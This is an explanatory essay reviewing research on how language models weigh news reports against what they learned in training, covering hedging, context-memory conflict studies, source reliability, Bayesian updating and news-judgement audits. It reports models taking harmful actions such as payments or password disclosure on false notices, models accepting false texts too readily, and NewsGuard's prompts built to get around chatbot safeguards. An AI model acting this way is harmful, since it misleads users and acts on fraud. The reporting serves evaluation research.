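The October version adds a rule that models taking actions should treat side effects as real even when they suspect a test. Mowshowitz wonders why the rule covers only side effects, since the intended effects of an action can do just as much harm. He also regrets that OpenAI now lets users override its separate principle on controlling side effects. A user who does so could remove a safeguard that would have stopped the model from acting irreversibly on a false report.

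### When to drop the hedge

A model that hedges constantly is tiresome, and users can no longer tell from its hedges which answers to doubt. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, of which 950 are well supported and 99% accurate, and 50 are poorly supported and 60% accurate. About 30 answers are wrong, including 20 of the poorly supported ones. If the model adds a caveat only to those 50, a user who checks every answer with a caveat will find 20 errors. If it adds the same caveat to all 1,000 and she has time to check only 50 at random, she will find one or two.

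Developers have noticed that users dislike needless caveats. OpenAI said that its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced them, and Anthropic tells Claude to keep caveats brief. But a model that uses fewer caveats may drop useful ones too. It needs to drop caveats only where its evidence is strong.

The threshold formula applies here too. If a plain statement that proves false is 19 times as bad as a needless caveat, the model should speak plainly once the probability is above 95%. The posterior for the pasted news agency article in the earlier calculation was about 65%, which is too low. Opening the story on the agency's own site raises it to about 95%, which is right at the threshold. A second, independent report with a likelihood ratio of 100 would raise it to about 99.95%, and the model should then state the event as a fact, with its date and a source.

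A model that accepts a report can still hedge about the details. By the time Maduro had pleaded not guilty in a New York court, a model that had read the coverage had no reason to write "if the reports are accurate" about his capture. It should have put its caveat on a photograph of him under guard at an airfield, because it had good reason to doubt that image.

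## How models weigh a report against what they learned

To choose well between accepting a report, denying it and hedging, a model has to weigh the report against its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. Researchers study this weighing by creating context-memory conflicts. They ask a model a question without any text to find out what it believes, then show it a text that gives a different answer and ask again. They record whether the second answer comes from the text, from memory or from neither.

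Recording only a model's answer is less precise than measuring the probability it assigns to a claim. If a text raises that probability from 1% to 40%, the model may still give its old answer and be counted as having ignored the text.

### Stubborn models and trusting models

Two early results seem to contradict each other. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that answered factual questions and replaced the correct name in each with a different one. Their models ignored the altered passage about 47% of the time. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used fluent passages that contradicted what models believed. When a model had no other source, it followed the passage about 96% of the time.

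Experiments of this kind often count following the text as success. *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding* (2024) reuses the method of Longpre and colleagues and treats the substituted name as the correct answer. That makes sense for a program that answers questions about a company's documents, but a model reading the news also has to reject false texts.

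A model can also follow a text without paying much attention to its meaning. *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts* (2024) describes a 2022 experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave models several passages, some of which had been altered so that they no longer supported an answer. The models largely ignored the changes and still answered with a plausible name from the passages.

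In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) gave models both correct and incorrect texts. They varied how far a text departed from the truth and measured how confident a model was in its first answer. Models followed an incorrect text less often when its error was larger, and more often when they had been less confident in their first answer. The table covers cases in which either the text or the model's first answer was correct, but not both.

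| Model | Followed the text when it was wrong | Followed the text when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 84% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted right texts equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many wrong ones, so Opus was much better at telling them apart. Whenever these 2024 models were given a wrong text in this comparison, they already had the right answer in memory, an advantage that a model lacks when it reads a false report about last week.

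### The same text under different instructions

Whether a model should follow a text depends on what the user wants. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied the task while keeping the conflict between the text and what the model had learned the same.

The researchers began with questions that have at least two acceptable answers. They counted an answer as the model's belief only if the model gave it under every wording of the question and rejected the alternatives. They did this to guard against sycophancy, because a model asked whether something is true tends to agree. For each belief, they prepared three passages. One agreed with the belief, one contradicted it plausibly, and one contradicted it absurdly. If a model believed that a boulder had made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible passage might say that Mars's gravity made them, and the absurd passage might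 say that a dance party did.

The model then received a passage with one of these tasks:

- copy the sentence that answers the question
- answer from the passage alone
- answer from its own knowledge and ignore the passage
- give both the passage's answer and its own
- answer from two passages that disagree, without being told which to trust.

All six models did worse when the passage contradicted what they had learned, except on copying, where the conflict made little difference. When GPT-5.2, the strongest model, had to answer from the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower for absurd passages than for ones that matched its knowledge. When it had to answer from its own knowledge, it scored 89.2% with a matching passage, 71.8% with an absurd contradiction and only 33.7% with a plausible one.

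A careful reader should also find the plausible passages more persuasive. They came from real sources with verified answers, so many may have been as true as the model's own belief. But the task was to report what the model already knew, and GPT-5.2 usually couldn't do that after reading a plausible passage.

This could lead a model to count the same evidence twice when it applies the odds rule to a news article. The rule requires the prior from before the article, but the model estimates it with the article in its context, which may already have raised the estimate. A developer could avoid this by asking a separate copy of the model, which hasn't seen the article, how likely such an event was.

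Sun and colleagues wanted models to present both answers when the two passages disagreed. All six models did this better when the contradicting passage was absurd. GPT-5.2 scored 66.6 with an absurd passage and 59.7 with a plausible one.

Sun and colleagues also tried adding an explanation of why the passage contradicted the usual view. This made models rely on the passage more, but repeating the passage to match the added length worked about as well or better. When models still made errors after repetition, they tended to give whichever answer appeared most often. A model that does this will give too much weight to a story that many websites have copied.

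Conflict can also distort the grading of experiments, because researchers often use one model to judge another's answers. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts on 50 answers with people's verdicts. Two people agreed with each other at 0.90, and GPT-4o agreed with people at 0.79, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a model correctly summarised a passage that recommended treating toothache with sandpaper and motor oil, but GPT-4o marked the summary wrong because the advice was dangerous. A grader like this might also mark down a model for correctly accepting news that is missing from the grader's training data.

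### An attempt to reconcile the results

The 47% and 96% figures above come from the summary of *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026), which argues that researchers have been comparing three different situations. In the first, the model sees one document and answers, and the quality of the document matters most. In the second, the model states its own answer before it sees the document, and its certainty matters most. In the third, the instructions tell the model which source to use, and they largely determine which one it uses.

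On this account, both early experiments belong to the first situation, but their texts differ in coherence. If a passage about *The Dark Knight* names the wrong director but goes on to discuss Christopher Nolan's other films, a model could notice that the name doesn't fit. A passage written around the wrong director from the start has no such mismatch.

To test the framework, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works, and showed them one false sentence for each. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The last column comes from 100 of these questions.

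| Model | Sentence alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

The evidence for the role of certainty is fairly good. Once GPT-5.5 had given its own answer, it switched to the false one for 94.6% of questions about obscure subjects and 71.0% of questions about famous ones. Three of the other models showed a similar drop, while Gemini showed hardly any. The odds rule requires a drop, because the better a model knows a fact, the lower its prior for a claim that contradicts it. (The paper's discussion of safety gives 94.6% as GPT-5.5's rate for well-known facts, but its own results give that figure for obscure ones.)

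It is less clear that stating an answer first made the models more resistant. In that condition, the second message also began "New source disagrees", which could have alerted the model to a conflict. When Jeripity Venkata instead quoted GPT-5.5's earlier answer back to it in a single message, without those words, the model followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time. The two conditions differ both in that wording and in whether the model gave its answer in an earlier turn, so either could explain the change.

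Jeripity Venkata calls the instruction about which source to use the most powerful variable in the study. This is true for four of the models. For DeepSeek, giving its own answer first lowered the rate by about 43 points, while changing the instruction from "use the document" to "use your own knowledge" lowered it by 29. The "use your own knowledge" instruction also warned that the document might contain errors, so it changed both the task and the information given about the source.

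The experiment doesn't test the explanation of the original contradiction, because every false text was a single sentence and the texts didn't vary in coherence. Jeripity Venkata acknowledges this. Models also changed a great deal between 2021 and 2023, which could explain part of the difference between the two studies. The size of that difference is uncertain too. The paper puts it at 49 points by subtracting the share of texts that models ignored in the earlier study from the share they followed in the later one. If the earlier models ignored 47% of the texts, they followed at most 53%, so the gap in following is at least 43 points.

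Another of the four contradictions the framework tries to resolve has a faulty reference. The framework contrasts *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* with a paper listed under Augenstein's name, but that paper's reference entry gives the preprint number of *Adaptive Chameleon*. Both sides may therefore come from the same study.

The framework is a useful warning against comparing percentages from experiments with different designs. More importantly, its data suggest that high rates of following a text are weak evidence that a model has come to believe it. Claude adopted the false answer 99.1% of the time when it saw the sentence alone, but only 7.6% of the time when asked to use its own knowledge with the same kind of sentence in view. In most cases, it had apparently answered as if the user wanted to know what the sentence said, without changing its mind.

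### How much the wording matters

The best evidence on coherence comes from *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), which tested 31 open-weight models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about the capital of Poland. Every model became more likely to give the false answer when the sentence was replaced with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens (words or pieces of words) making the same claim. The median increase was 19 percentage points.

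That supports the claim about coherence, but a longer text can evidently change an answer even when it contains no argument for it. Inserting a paragraph about plant cells between the false sentence and the question sometimes also raised the rate, from 29% to 93% in Pythia 2.8B. In some Qwen3 and Ministral models, the same kind of irrelevant text lowered the rate by as much as 28 and 39 points, respectively.

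Larger models kept to their memorised answers more often, partly because small models had memorised less. Several small models could not name the author of any book in the test, even without a conflicting text, so they had no memorised answer to keep to. Models also tended to favour memorised facts more strongly when the facts were about frequently mentioned countries, but only 17 of the 31 showed this clearly, and the effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models.

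The training that turns a raw model into an assistant had no consistent effect on how much models relied on memory. It reduced that reliance by about 13 points on average in the Qwen3 family but increased it by about 21 points in Ministral's Instruct models.

Rewording the question had the largest effect. For Qwen3-14B, replacing a question-and-answer format with the opening "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the rate of memorised answers by up to 95 percentage points, according to the paper's results, though its abstract gives a maximum of 80. The prompts were short and artificial, and the largest model had 32 billion parameters, so leading chatbots may vary less with wording. Still, a researcher who tests only one wording can't conclude that a model generally repeats memorised answers or generally follows the report it is given.

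### Whether models notice who is speaking

The texts discussed so far had no named source. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take a source's reliability into account.

Researchers asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as the number of pupils per teacher in Angola in 1984. After each answer, they told the model that a named news site had given a certain figure, and asked what it thought now. The figure was the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three. The 132 sites included popular and obscure ones of both high and low reliability, according to a score that combines several existing ratings. The experiment included nearly 670,000 trials.

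The researchers then calculated the correlation between a site's reliability and how far the model moved its answer. A value of 1 would mean models always moved their answers further for more reliable sites, and 0 would mean no relationship. All 13 models scored between 0.02 and 0.06. This means that when two sites made the same claim, a model moved its answer further for the more reliable one 51% or 52% of the time.

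Models hardly relied on either popularity or reliability, though they relied on popularity about twice as much. The size of the change had a correlation of 0.07 with popularity and 0.03 with reliability.

In a further test, models rated each site's reliability before they updated. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with the real scores, so the ratings were partly accurate. The sizes of their updates had a correlation of 0.46 with those ratings, so the updates partly reflected them. With both weaknesses combined, the correlation between real reliability and update size was still only 0.09. Asking a model to rate its source first is an easy improvement, but it doesn't make the model's updates closely match the source's real reliability.

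One objection is that the models had only the user's word that a site had said anything. The researchers therefore told two models that a web search had confirmed the quotation, or presented it as a search result, and got similar results. A better objection is that a site's general reliability may not indicate how accurate its statistics are. A gossip site can copy a World Bank figure as accurately as a newspaper can. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that reliability can depend on the subject, and say that nobody has ratings by subject on a large scale.

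They also measured whether models moved more when a claim would bring them closer to the truth. Most didn't, and models that started out wrong moved away from the truth slightly more often than towards it. The test was hard, because four of the five multipliers produced a false figure, and a model that doesn't know Angola's ratio has little way of telling whether the figure it reads is too high or too low. Models made the best use of outside claims on subjects they already knew well.

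Newer and larger models were better at keeping their correct answers when given a false figure. GPT-5 kept 92% of them, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But newer and larger models were no better at weighing sources. This gap is worrying because a model knows least about news after its cutoff and has to rely most on sources there. GPT-5 was the newest model in the test, and later models may have closed the gap.

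Wording can show how information was obtained even when no source is named. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, compared "Here is something else you learned" with "Someone said that". In an example from the paper's introduction, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water-splashing festival nearby should weaken that conclusion. Each test item gave a model a scene and a statement about it, then a new sentence that made the statement more or less likely. The model gave the statement a probability before and after seeing the new sentence.

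Jhang tested 15 setups, including OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. When the new sentence was something "you learned", all 15 moved in the right direction, by an average of 16 to 29 points. When it was something "someone said", 13 moved 2.0 to 8.9 points less.

For gpt-6.1-sol, the average movement fell by 5.4 points from 25.3, or about a fifth. If a false remark would leave the estimate unchanged, a listener who thinks the speaker has an 80% chance of being right should discount the remark by that much. This discount seems reasonable for a stranger's remark about an everyday scene.

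Gpt-6.1-sol and the small model OLMo 2 behaved oddly in ways the averages don't show. Gpt-6.1-sol discounted hearsay against a statement by about a third and hearsay in its favour by only a tenth, while OLMo 2 discounted only hearsay in favour. Gpt-6.1-sol also moved its estimate in the wrong direction more often, in 11.7% of cases instead of 9.2%. A listener who merely trusted the speaker less would move less, but in the same direction. Jhang doesn't claim how large the updates should have been, because the test items specify only their direction.

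Jhang's experiment used only ordinary scenes, so it can't show whether models become more cautious as a claim becomes stranger. A flat discount of a fifth would be far too small for astonishing news from an unknown source.

Jhang also cites work by Schuster and colleagues, who found that models prefer institutional sources to individuals and social media. Repeating the less credible source's claim several times reversed that preference. This result and the effect of repetition in *Task Matters* both suggest that models tend to treat copies of a claim as confirmations.

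### Two tests against Bayes' theorem

The odds calculations in the earlier sections use Bayes' theorem. Two studies from 2025 compared models' updates with the theorem and reached rather different conclusions.

*From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) measured how confident GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were in answers to questions when given different kinds of evidence. It used three measures of confidence, one of which was asking the models directly. By Bayes' theorem, evidence for an answer should raise confidence in it, evidence against it should lower confidence, and irrelevant text should have no effect. The table shows GPT-4o's results on science questions.

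| Evidence in the context | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Correct | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Correct, with false sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |

Correct evidence affected the models' confidence as it should. Irrelevant evidence lowered confidence about as much as false evidence did, but lowered it less when it came from a completely different field. Across the three methods, only GPT-4o's stated confidence fell significantly in response to false evidence. Kim and colleagues conclude that models follow Bayes' theorem when evidence supports an answer but not reliably otherwise.

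The finding on false evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers measured confidence in whatever answer the model gave. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one answer, reads a false text, and becomes 90% sure of another. It no longer believes the first answer, but its average confidence is the same. When GPT-3.5 read false reasoning about arithmetic problems, its confidence rose from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. It may have switched answers in a similar way, which would mean that it did update its beliefs but trusted the false text too readily.

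Kim and colleagues also found that stronger evidence, including evidence from more credible sources, raised models' stated confidence but didn't always improve accuracy. This seems to conflict with the near-zero effect of reliability that Ashkinaze and colleagues measured. The results may differ because the experiments presented sources differently. Kim and colleagues contrasted authoritative sources with anonymous online posts, an obvious difference in quality. Ashkinaze and colleagues named real news sites, so a model had to recall each site's reputation and then apply it.

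In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of changing answers by measuring the odds between two fixed possibilities. In one example, a speaker's favourite author is either William Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measured the probability that a model gives each name before and after the speaker says "I prefer reading social observers". They also measured how probable the model finds that remark from an admirer of each author. The ratio of these last two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, which determines how much the model should change its odds according to its own probabilities.

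Every model's actual updates correlated positively with the expected ones, with coefficients ranging from 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.74 for the largest Qwen 2.5. The correlation rose steadily with model size, and Imran and colleagues conclude that larger and more capable models are more consistent with Bayes' theorem.

All the models also updated too little. For the largest Qwen 2.5 model, the slope between expected and actual updates was 0.48 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be perfect. If the model's own likelihoods implied that the odds should rise a hundredfold, they would typically rise about ninefold. Imran and colleagues don't know why. Measurement error could be part of the reason, because random noise in the expected updates flattens the measured slope.

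The two conclusions are compatible, because larger models can come closer to Bayes' theorem and still be far from following it. The studies also tested different things. Kim and colleagues asked chatbots about facts, while Imran and colleagues tested only the internal consistency of models with up to 14 billion parameters that had not yet been trained as assistants. A model could be consistent and still be badly wrong about the news. For example, a model that assumes people invent coups as often as they report real ones would reject every report of a coup, even if its updates were perfectly coherent.

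### True stories that models call fake

News articles differ from these test sentences in style and subject, and some models seem more likely to judge an article fake because of its subject. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, gave four models 1,421 true entertainment stories and 379 true hard-news stories from the same collection and asked them to judge from the text alone whether each was real or fake.

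DeepSeek-V3.2 called 17.5% of the true entertainment stories fake, compared with 7.4% of the true hard news stories. GPT-5.2 called 20.9% and 12.1% fake, respectively. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash made few such mistakes, with no clear difference between the two kinds of story.

Entertainment reporters can break important stories. In 2009 the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before television networks confirmed it. A model that discounted the report because of the site's usual subjects might have denied one of the year's biggest stories.

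Writing style doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Lai had 50 entertainment stories rewritten in the style of hard news, DeepSeek called as many of them fake as before, and GPT-5.2's rate rose from 22% to 32%. Lai also read the two models' reasons for 85 of their false denials. In 29 cases the main reason was that nobody could verify claims about a person's private life, in 21 it was that entertainment journalism in general is unreliable, and in six it was both. A claim that can't be verified may still be true, but the prompt allowed only "real" or "fake" as verdicts. The models might have used a third option if they had been given one.

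A higher rate of false denials for one kind of news can be reasonable. If celebrity stories are more often invented, a sensible reader will doubt them more from the start and will wrongly reject more of the true ones. To show that the models doubted too much, Lai would need to compare how much they doubted each kind of story with how often that kind is false.

DeepSeek's verdicts were weak evidence of whether a story was true. In a separate set of fake entertainment stories, it called 51.3% fake, about three times the rate at which it called true ones fake. If half of all entertainment stories were false, a verdict of "fake" would be right only about 75% of the time. When Lai repeated the question for the 249 true entertainment stories that DeepSeek had called fake, it also changed its verdict on 94, although the settings were meant to keep its answers constant.

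Telling DeepSeek that it was a fact-checker of entertainment news helped. It then accepted 77 of the 155 stories it had rejected a second time in the repeat test, and it was no worse at spotting fakes. The same instruction did little for GPT-5.2.

### When the old fact and the new report are both true

Most of these experiments use texts that contradict settled facts. For example, Warsaw is the capital of Poland, so a text that gives the capital as London is either false or a joke. A model can accept such a text only by concluding that what it learned was wrong.

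News usually doesn't contradict what a model learned. Fouilhé and colleagues mention that Argentina's men were football world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose knowledge ends in 2025 can be 99.9% sure that Argentina won in 2022 and still give them, say, a 15% chance of being champions in August 2026, so a report of Spain's victory is consistent with everything it learned. A model that followed half of all texts of each kind would accept the claims about Poland far too often and the reports about football far too rarely.

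An experiment that uses only settled facts can't show whether a model understands that some of what it learned may be out of date. With or without that understanding, a model should keep saying that Warsaw is the capital of Poland when a report contradicts it. The experiment also needs facts that change, such as the current champion, president or price of something, because only a model with that understanding will recognise that its information about them may be old.

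Models should be more willing to update their answers about facts that change, but some evidence suggests they do the opposite. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes her group's experiments with facts that never change, facts that change over time and facts that people dispute. A conflicting text was less likely to change a model's answer about facts that change regularly than about facts that never do. The frequency with which a fact changes predicted this resistance better than the popularity of its subject. Jeripity Venkata measured change by the number of edits to a subject's database entry and found no such effect, but those questions were mostly about stable facts, such as who directed a film.

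Laboratory tests may exaggerate how much models resist a text that conflicts with what they learned. Augenstein reports that models resisted documents from real searches less, and that outright contradictions were also rare in those documents. This fits the earlier finding that chatbots seldom overrode the news they had retrieved.

Models may be more likely to resist real news, however, because articles about a change usually mention what came before it. A report of the 2026 final will name Argentina as the defending champions, and a report of a new president will name the old one. Sun and colleagues describe work by Kortukov and colleagues, who found that models generally updated well from real documents but tended to keep a wrong answer if it appeared anywhere in the text.

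## Measuring and training good judgement

A model that still answers that Warsaw is the capital of Poland after being given a contrary report may be judging well, or it may just reject any report that contradicts its training. To find out which, a researcher needs to test it on surprising reports from after its cutoff, some true and some invented, and count both false denials and false acceptances.

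### A matched test

Suppose a researcher collects 100 surprising events that happened after a model's cutoff and pairs each with an equally dramatic invented event. If a prime minister resigned over a forged diploma, the invented event might be the resignation of a similar country's prime minister over a forged military record. Old forecasts can help with the matching. If forecasters gave the real resignation a 2% chance a month beforehand, they should have given the other prime minister's resignation about the same chance. One writer then turns both events into articles of the same length, with similar numbers of names and quotations, and attributes both to the same news agency.

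The model reads each article in a new conversation, sometimes with a search tool. In some conversations the researcher asks how likely it is that the event happened. In others she asks a practical question, such as whether to postpone a trip to the capital, and records the advice.

She should keep these conversations separate, because asking a model for a rating can change what it does next. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models false notices asking for things like payments or passwords, along with simulated tools for carrying out the requests. The models took the harmful action 15 percentage points more often on average when they didn't have to rate a notice's credibility first.

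If the true and invented articles are perfectly matched, even an excellent model can't tell them apart without search. The best it can do is give every report about a 50% chance of being true, or answer that it can't confirm the event. The half without search therefore measures whether a model expresses uncertainty when it can't tell whether a report is true. With search, a good model should find coverage of the true events and none of the invented ones.

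Outside a test, reports differ in source and plausibility, and a model should take both into account. The researcher can check this with a second set of articles, where a careful news agency reports a resignation in one version and a rumour account reports the same resignation in another. The model should assign the resignation a clearly higher probability when the agency reports it.

### Leaks and telltale style

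If a model separates the matched pairs without search, the test is flawed, perhaps because the model already knew about the true events. *One Fabrication Is Enough* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) checked for this by asking five models about 20 dated events from 2026 without giving them any articles. Every model answered "unknown" every time.

That check is sensible, but a model's answers can understate what it learned in training, as GPT-4o's seemed to when Paleka and colleagues asked it about Biden and Xi. A stricter check is to show the model one-line descriptions of all 200 events and ask how likely each is. If the true events get higher probabilities on average, either the model learned about some of them in training or the invented ones are less plausible. Either way, the researcher needs better pairs.

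Writing style can also reveal which articles are false. If the true articles come from newspapers and a language model writes the false ones, the model under test may only be recognising machine-written prose. Zhang and Stadie screened their invented articles for unusual style, searched the web for any real report of each event, and had people review the results. They also ran a detector of machine-written text, but kept the articles it flagged, because discarding them would have left only those that detectors rate as most human. About a third of their invented articles about shares fell outside the detector's range for genuine news. Having one writer produce both articles in each pair avoids most of this problem, though real events may still have odder details than a writer would invent.

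The invented events also have to be false, which can be hard to ensure. Kanaan and colleagues asked models to write misleading stories about recent events and kept the ones that another model rated credible and worth sharing. Two people examined 150 of these and classed 114 as true, 28 as unverifiable, 8 as misleading and none as verifiably false. A test that counted all such stories as false would penalise models for believing the true ones. An invented resignation can also come true while the test is running, so researchers should recheck every event before scoring.

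Searching the live web also makes invented events too easy to detect, because there are no hoax pages about them, unlike the story of Trump and the rabies. Researchers shouldn't publish hoaxes to make the test harder, but they can let the model search a private, frozen archive of genuine news, as Zhang and Stadie did, and add the invented articles there, where the public won't read them.

### Telling discernment from suspicion

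Suppose that in a test of true and false reports, model A believes 90% of the true reports and 40% of the false ones, while model B believes 50% of the true and 5% of the false. A wrongly rejects far fewer true reports than B, but it also accepts far more false ones. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of how well each model distinguishes true reports from false ones and how readily it believes reports in general.

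The theory assumes that every report gives the model some impression of truth, which is stronger on average for true reports. The impressions form two overlapping bell curves, one for true reports and one for false, and the model believes any report whose impression is above its threshold. D-prime is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, and it measures how well the model distinguishes true reports from false ones. A more suspicious model has a higher threshold, which does not affect d-prime.

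D-prime compares H, the share of true reports the model believes, with F, the share of false reports it believes. The researcher first converts each share into a z-score, which is the point on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which that share of the curve lies. The z-scores of 40%, 50% and 90% are −0.25, 0 and 1.28. D-prime is z(H) − z(F), and the threshold, or criterion, is −(z(H) + z(F))/2. A negative criterion means that the model leans towards belief, and a positive one means that it leans towards doubt.

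| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True reports believed | 90% | 50% |
| False reports believed | 40% | 5% |
| d-prime | 1.28 − (−0.25) = 1.53 | 0 − (−1.64) = 1.64 |
| Criterion | −0.51 | 0.82 |

The two models are about equally good at telling true reports from false ones. If A raised its threshold until it believed only 5% of false reports, it would believe about 46% of the true ones, nearly the same as B. With 100 reports of each kind, the difference between d-primes of 1.5 and 1.6 could easily be chance, and we would need several thousand of each to be confident that B is better. The model with some judgement in the earlier example, which believed 90% of true reports and 10% of false ones, has a d-prime of 2.56 and is much better than either.

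Which of the two a developer should prefer depends on how many of the reports that users bring are true.

| Share of reports that are true | Model A's errors | Model B's errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34% | 14% |
| 50% | 25% | 27.5% |
| 90% | 13% | 45.5% |

If the two kinds of error do equal harm, B would suit a program that screens a feed full of rumours, and A would suit a chatbot whose users mostly ask about real news. If one kind does more harm, the developer can choose a threshold by weighing the harms, as in the decision about the flight.

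Warnings about misinformation can raise a model's threshold for acting on a report without improving its discernment. Kanaan and colleagues paired each false notice with a legitimate one from the same fictional organisation. A simple forewarning reduced Gemini-3.6-Flash's harmful actions from 29% of the false notices to 7%, but its correct actions on the legitimate notices also fell, from 89% to 48%. On these figures, d-prime, which measures discernment, fell from about 1.8 to 1.4, while the criterion, which measures the threshold, rose from −0.3 to 0.8. The models' credibility ratings separated false notices from legitimate ones better after the warning, so a researcher who looked only at the ratings would have missed the drop in correct actions.

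The threshold depends on the prompt as well as the model. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models whether texts were written by AI, and raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. In many comparisons a model gave almost every text the same answer, which makes d-prime hard to estimate. In the other 14, the threshold shifted reliably every time and d-prime only three times. A researcher who tells one model that half the articles are fake should therefore tell every model the same.

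### Scoring probabilities

A model can give the same yes-or-no verdict whether it is 51% sure or 99% sure. Asking for probabilities shows the difference and lets evaluators check whether the model is calibrated. But calibration alone is not enough. If half the reports are true, a model that gives every report a 50% probability is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the user distinguish true reports from false ones.

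The Brier score rewards both calibration and discernment. It is the average squared difference between the model's probability for each report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't, while a probability of 50% scores 0.25 either way. A model gets its best expected score by giving the probability it actually holds, so exaggerating doesn't improve its expected score.

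In an invented example, a model assigns a 99% probability of being true to 50 reports, of which 35 are true, and 1% to 50 others, of which 15 are true. Its Brier score is 0.29, worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50% to every report. If it had assigned 70% and 30% to the same two groups, it would have scored 0.21. That improvement comes entirely from the change in confidence, because the model separates true reports from false ones equally well in both cases.

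Because the test contains equal numbers of true and false reports, it can make a sensible model look overconfident. If 90% of the news that users paste into a chatbot is true, a model that has learned this starts from odds of 9 to 1 that a report is true, while the odds in the test are 1 to 1. The researcher can correct for this by dividing the model's odds by nine. A stated probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, then becomes about 2 to 1, or 68%.

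Few tests of news judgement collect the probabilities that these scores require. Lai did ask for a credibility score between 0 and 1 with each verdict of real or fake, but such a number can be scored as a probability only if the instructions define it as one.

### Audits that use only false claims

The best-known audits of chatbots and news measure only how often chatbots accept false claims. NewsGuard tests chatbots on ten false claims in each audit. Euronews (2025) reports that NewsGuard puts each claim in a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt designed to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

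NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares August 2024 with August 2025. The last row of the table is the remainder after the other two rows.

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Debunked it | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard's headline is about the first row, but the last row also rose. NewsGuard calls the change a "structural tradeoff", because chatbots that gained web search stopped declining to answer and began to rely on unreliable pages. Its press release adds that the failure rate, counting refusals as failures, fell from 49% to 35%. Both descriptions are accurate. Among the questions chatbots answered, the share of false answers rose from 26% to 35%, but the questions they used to decline may have been harder.

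The audit can't show whether judgement got better or worse, because it tested only false claims. A chatbot that declined 31% of questions about false claims probably declined many about real events too. If the newer chatbots confirm far more true news than the old ones did, they may be more discerning despite repeating more falsehoods. But they may only have become more trusting, believing whatever they find.

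Ten claims is also a small sample. If one claim fools every chatbot in one month and none in the next, the rate falls by ten points. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims 20% of the time. The rate therefore rose by 15 points in the following month, almost as much as it rose over the whole year. A comparison that ended in July would have shown hardly any change. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — May 2026* (2026) again used ten false claims.

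More recent results look better, though they have the same gap. In July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions about 15 false stories. Huo reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR marked strictly, counting mixed answers as failures. A full debunk had to begin with an accurate answer or challenge, analyse the claim accurately at some point and reach the right conclusion. Meta AI, for example, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use.

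NPR's material would make a good matched test. Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, and pro-Kremlin outlets blamed Ukraine. NPR asked chatbots why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all of them challenged the question. Asking other copies of the same chatbots why Russia had shelled it would have shown whether they could also accept the true account.

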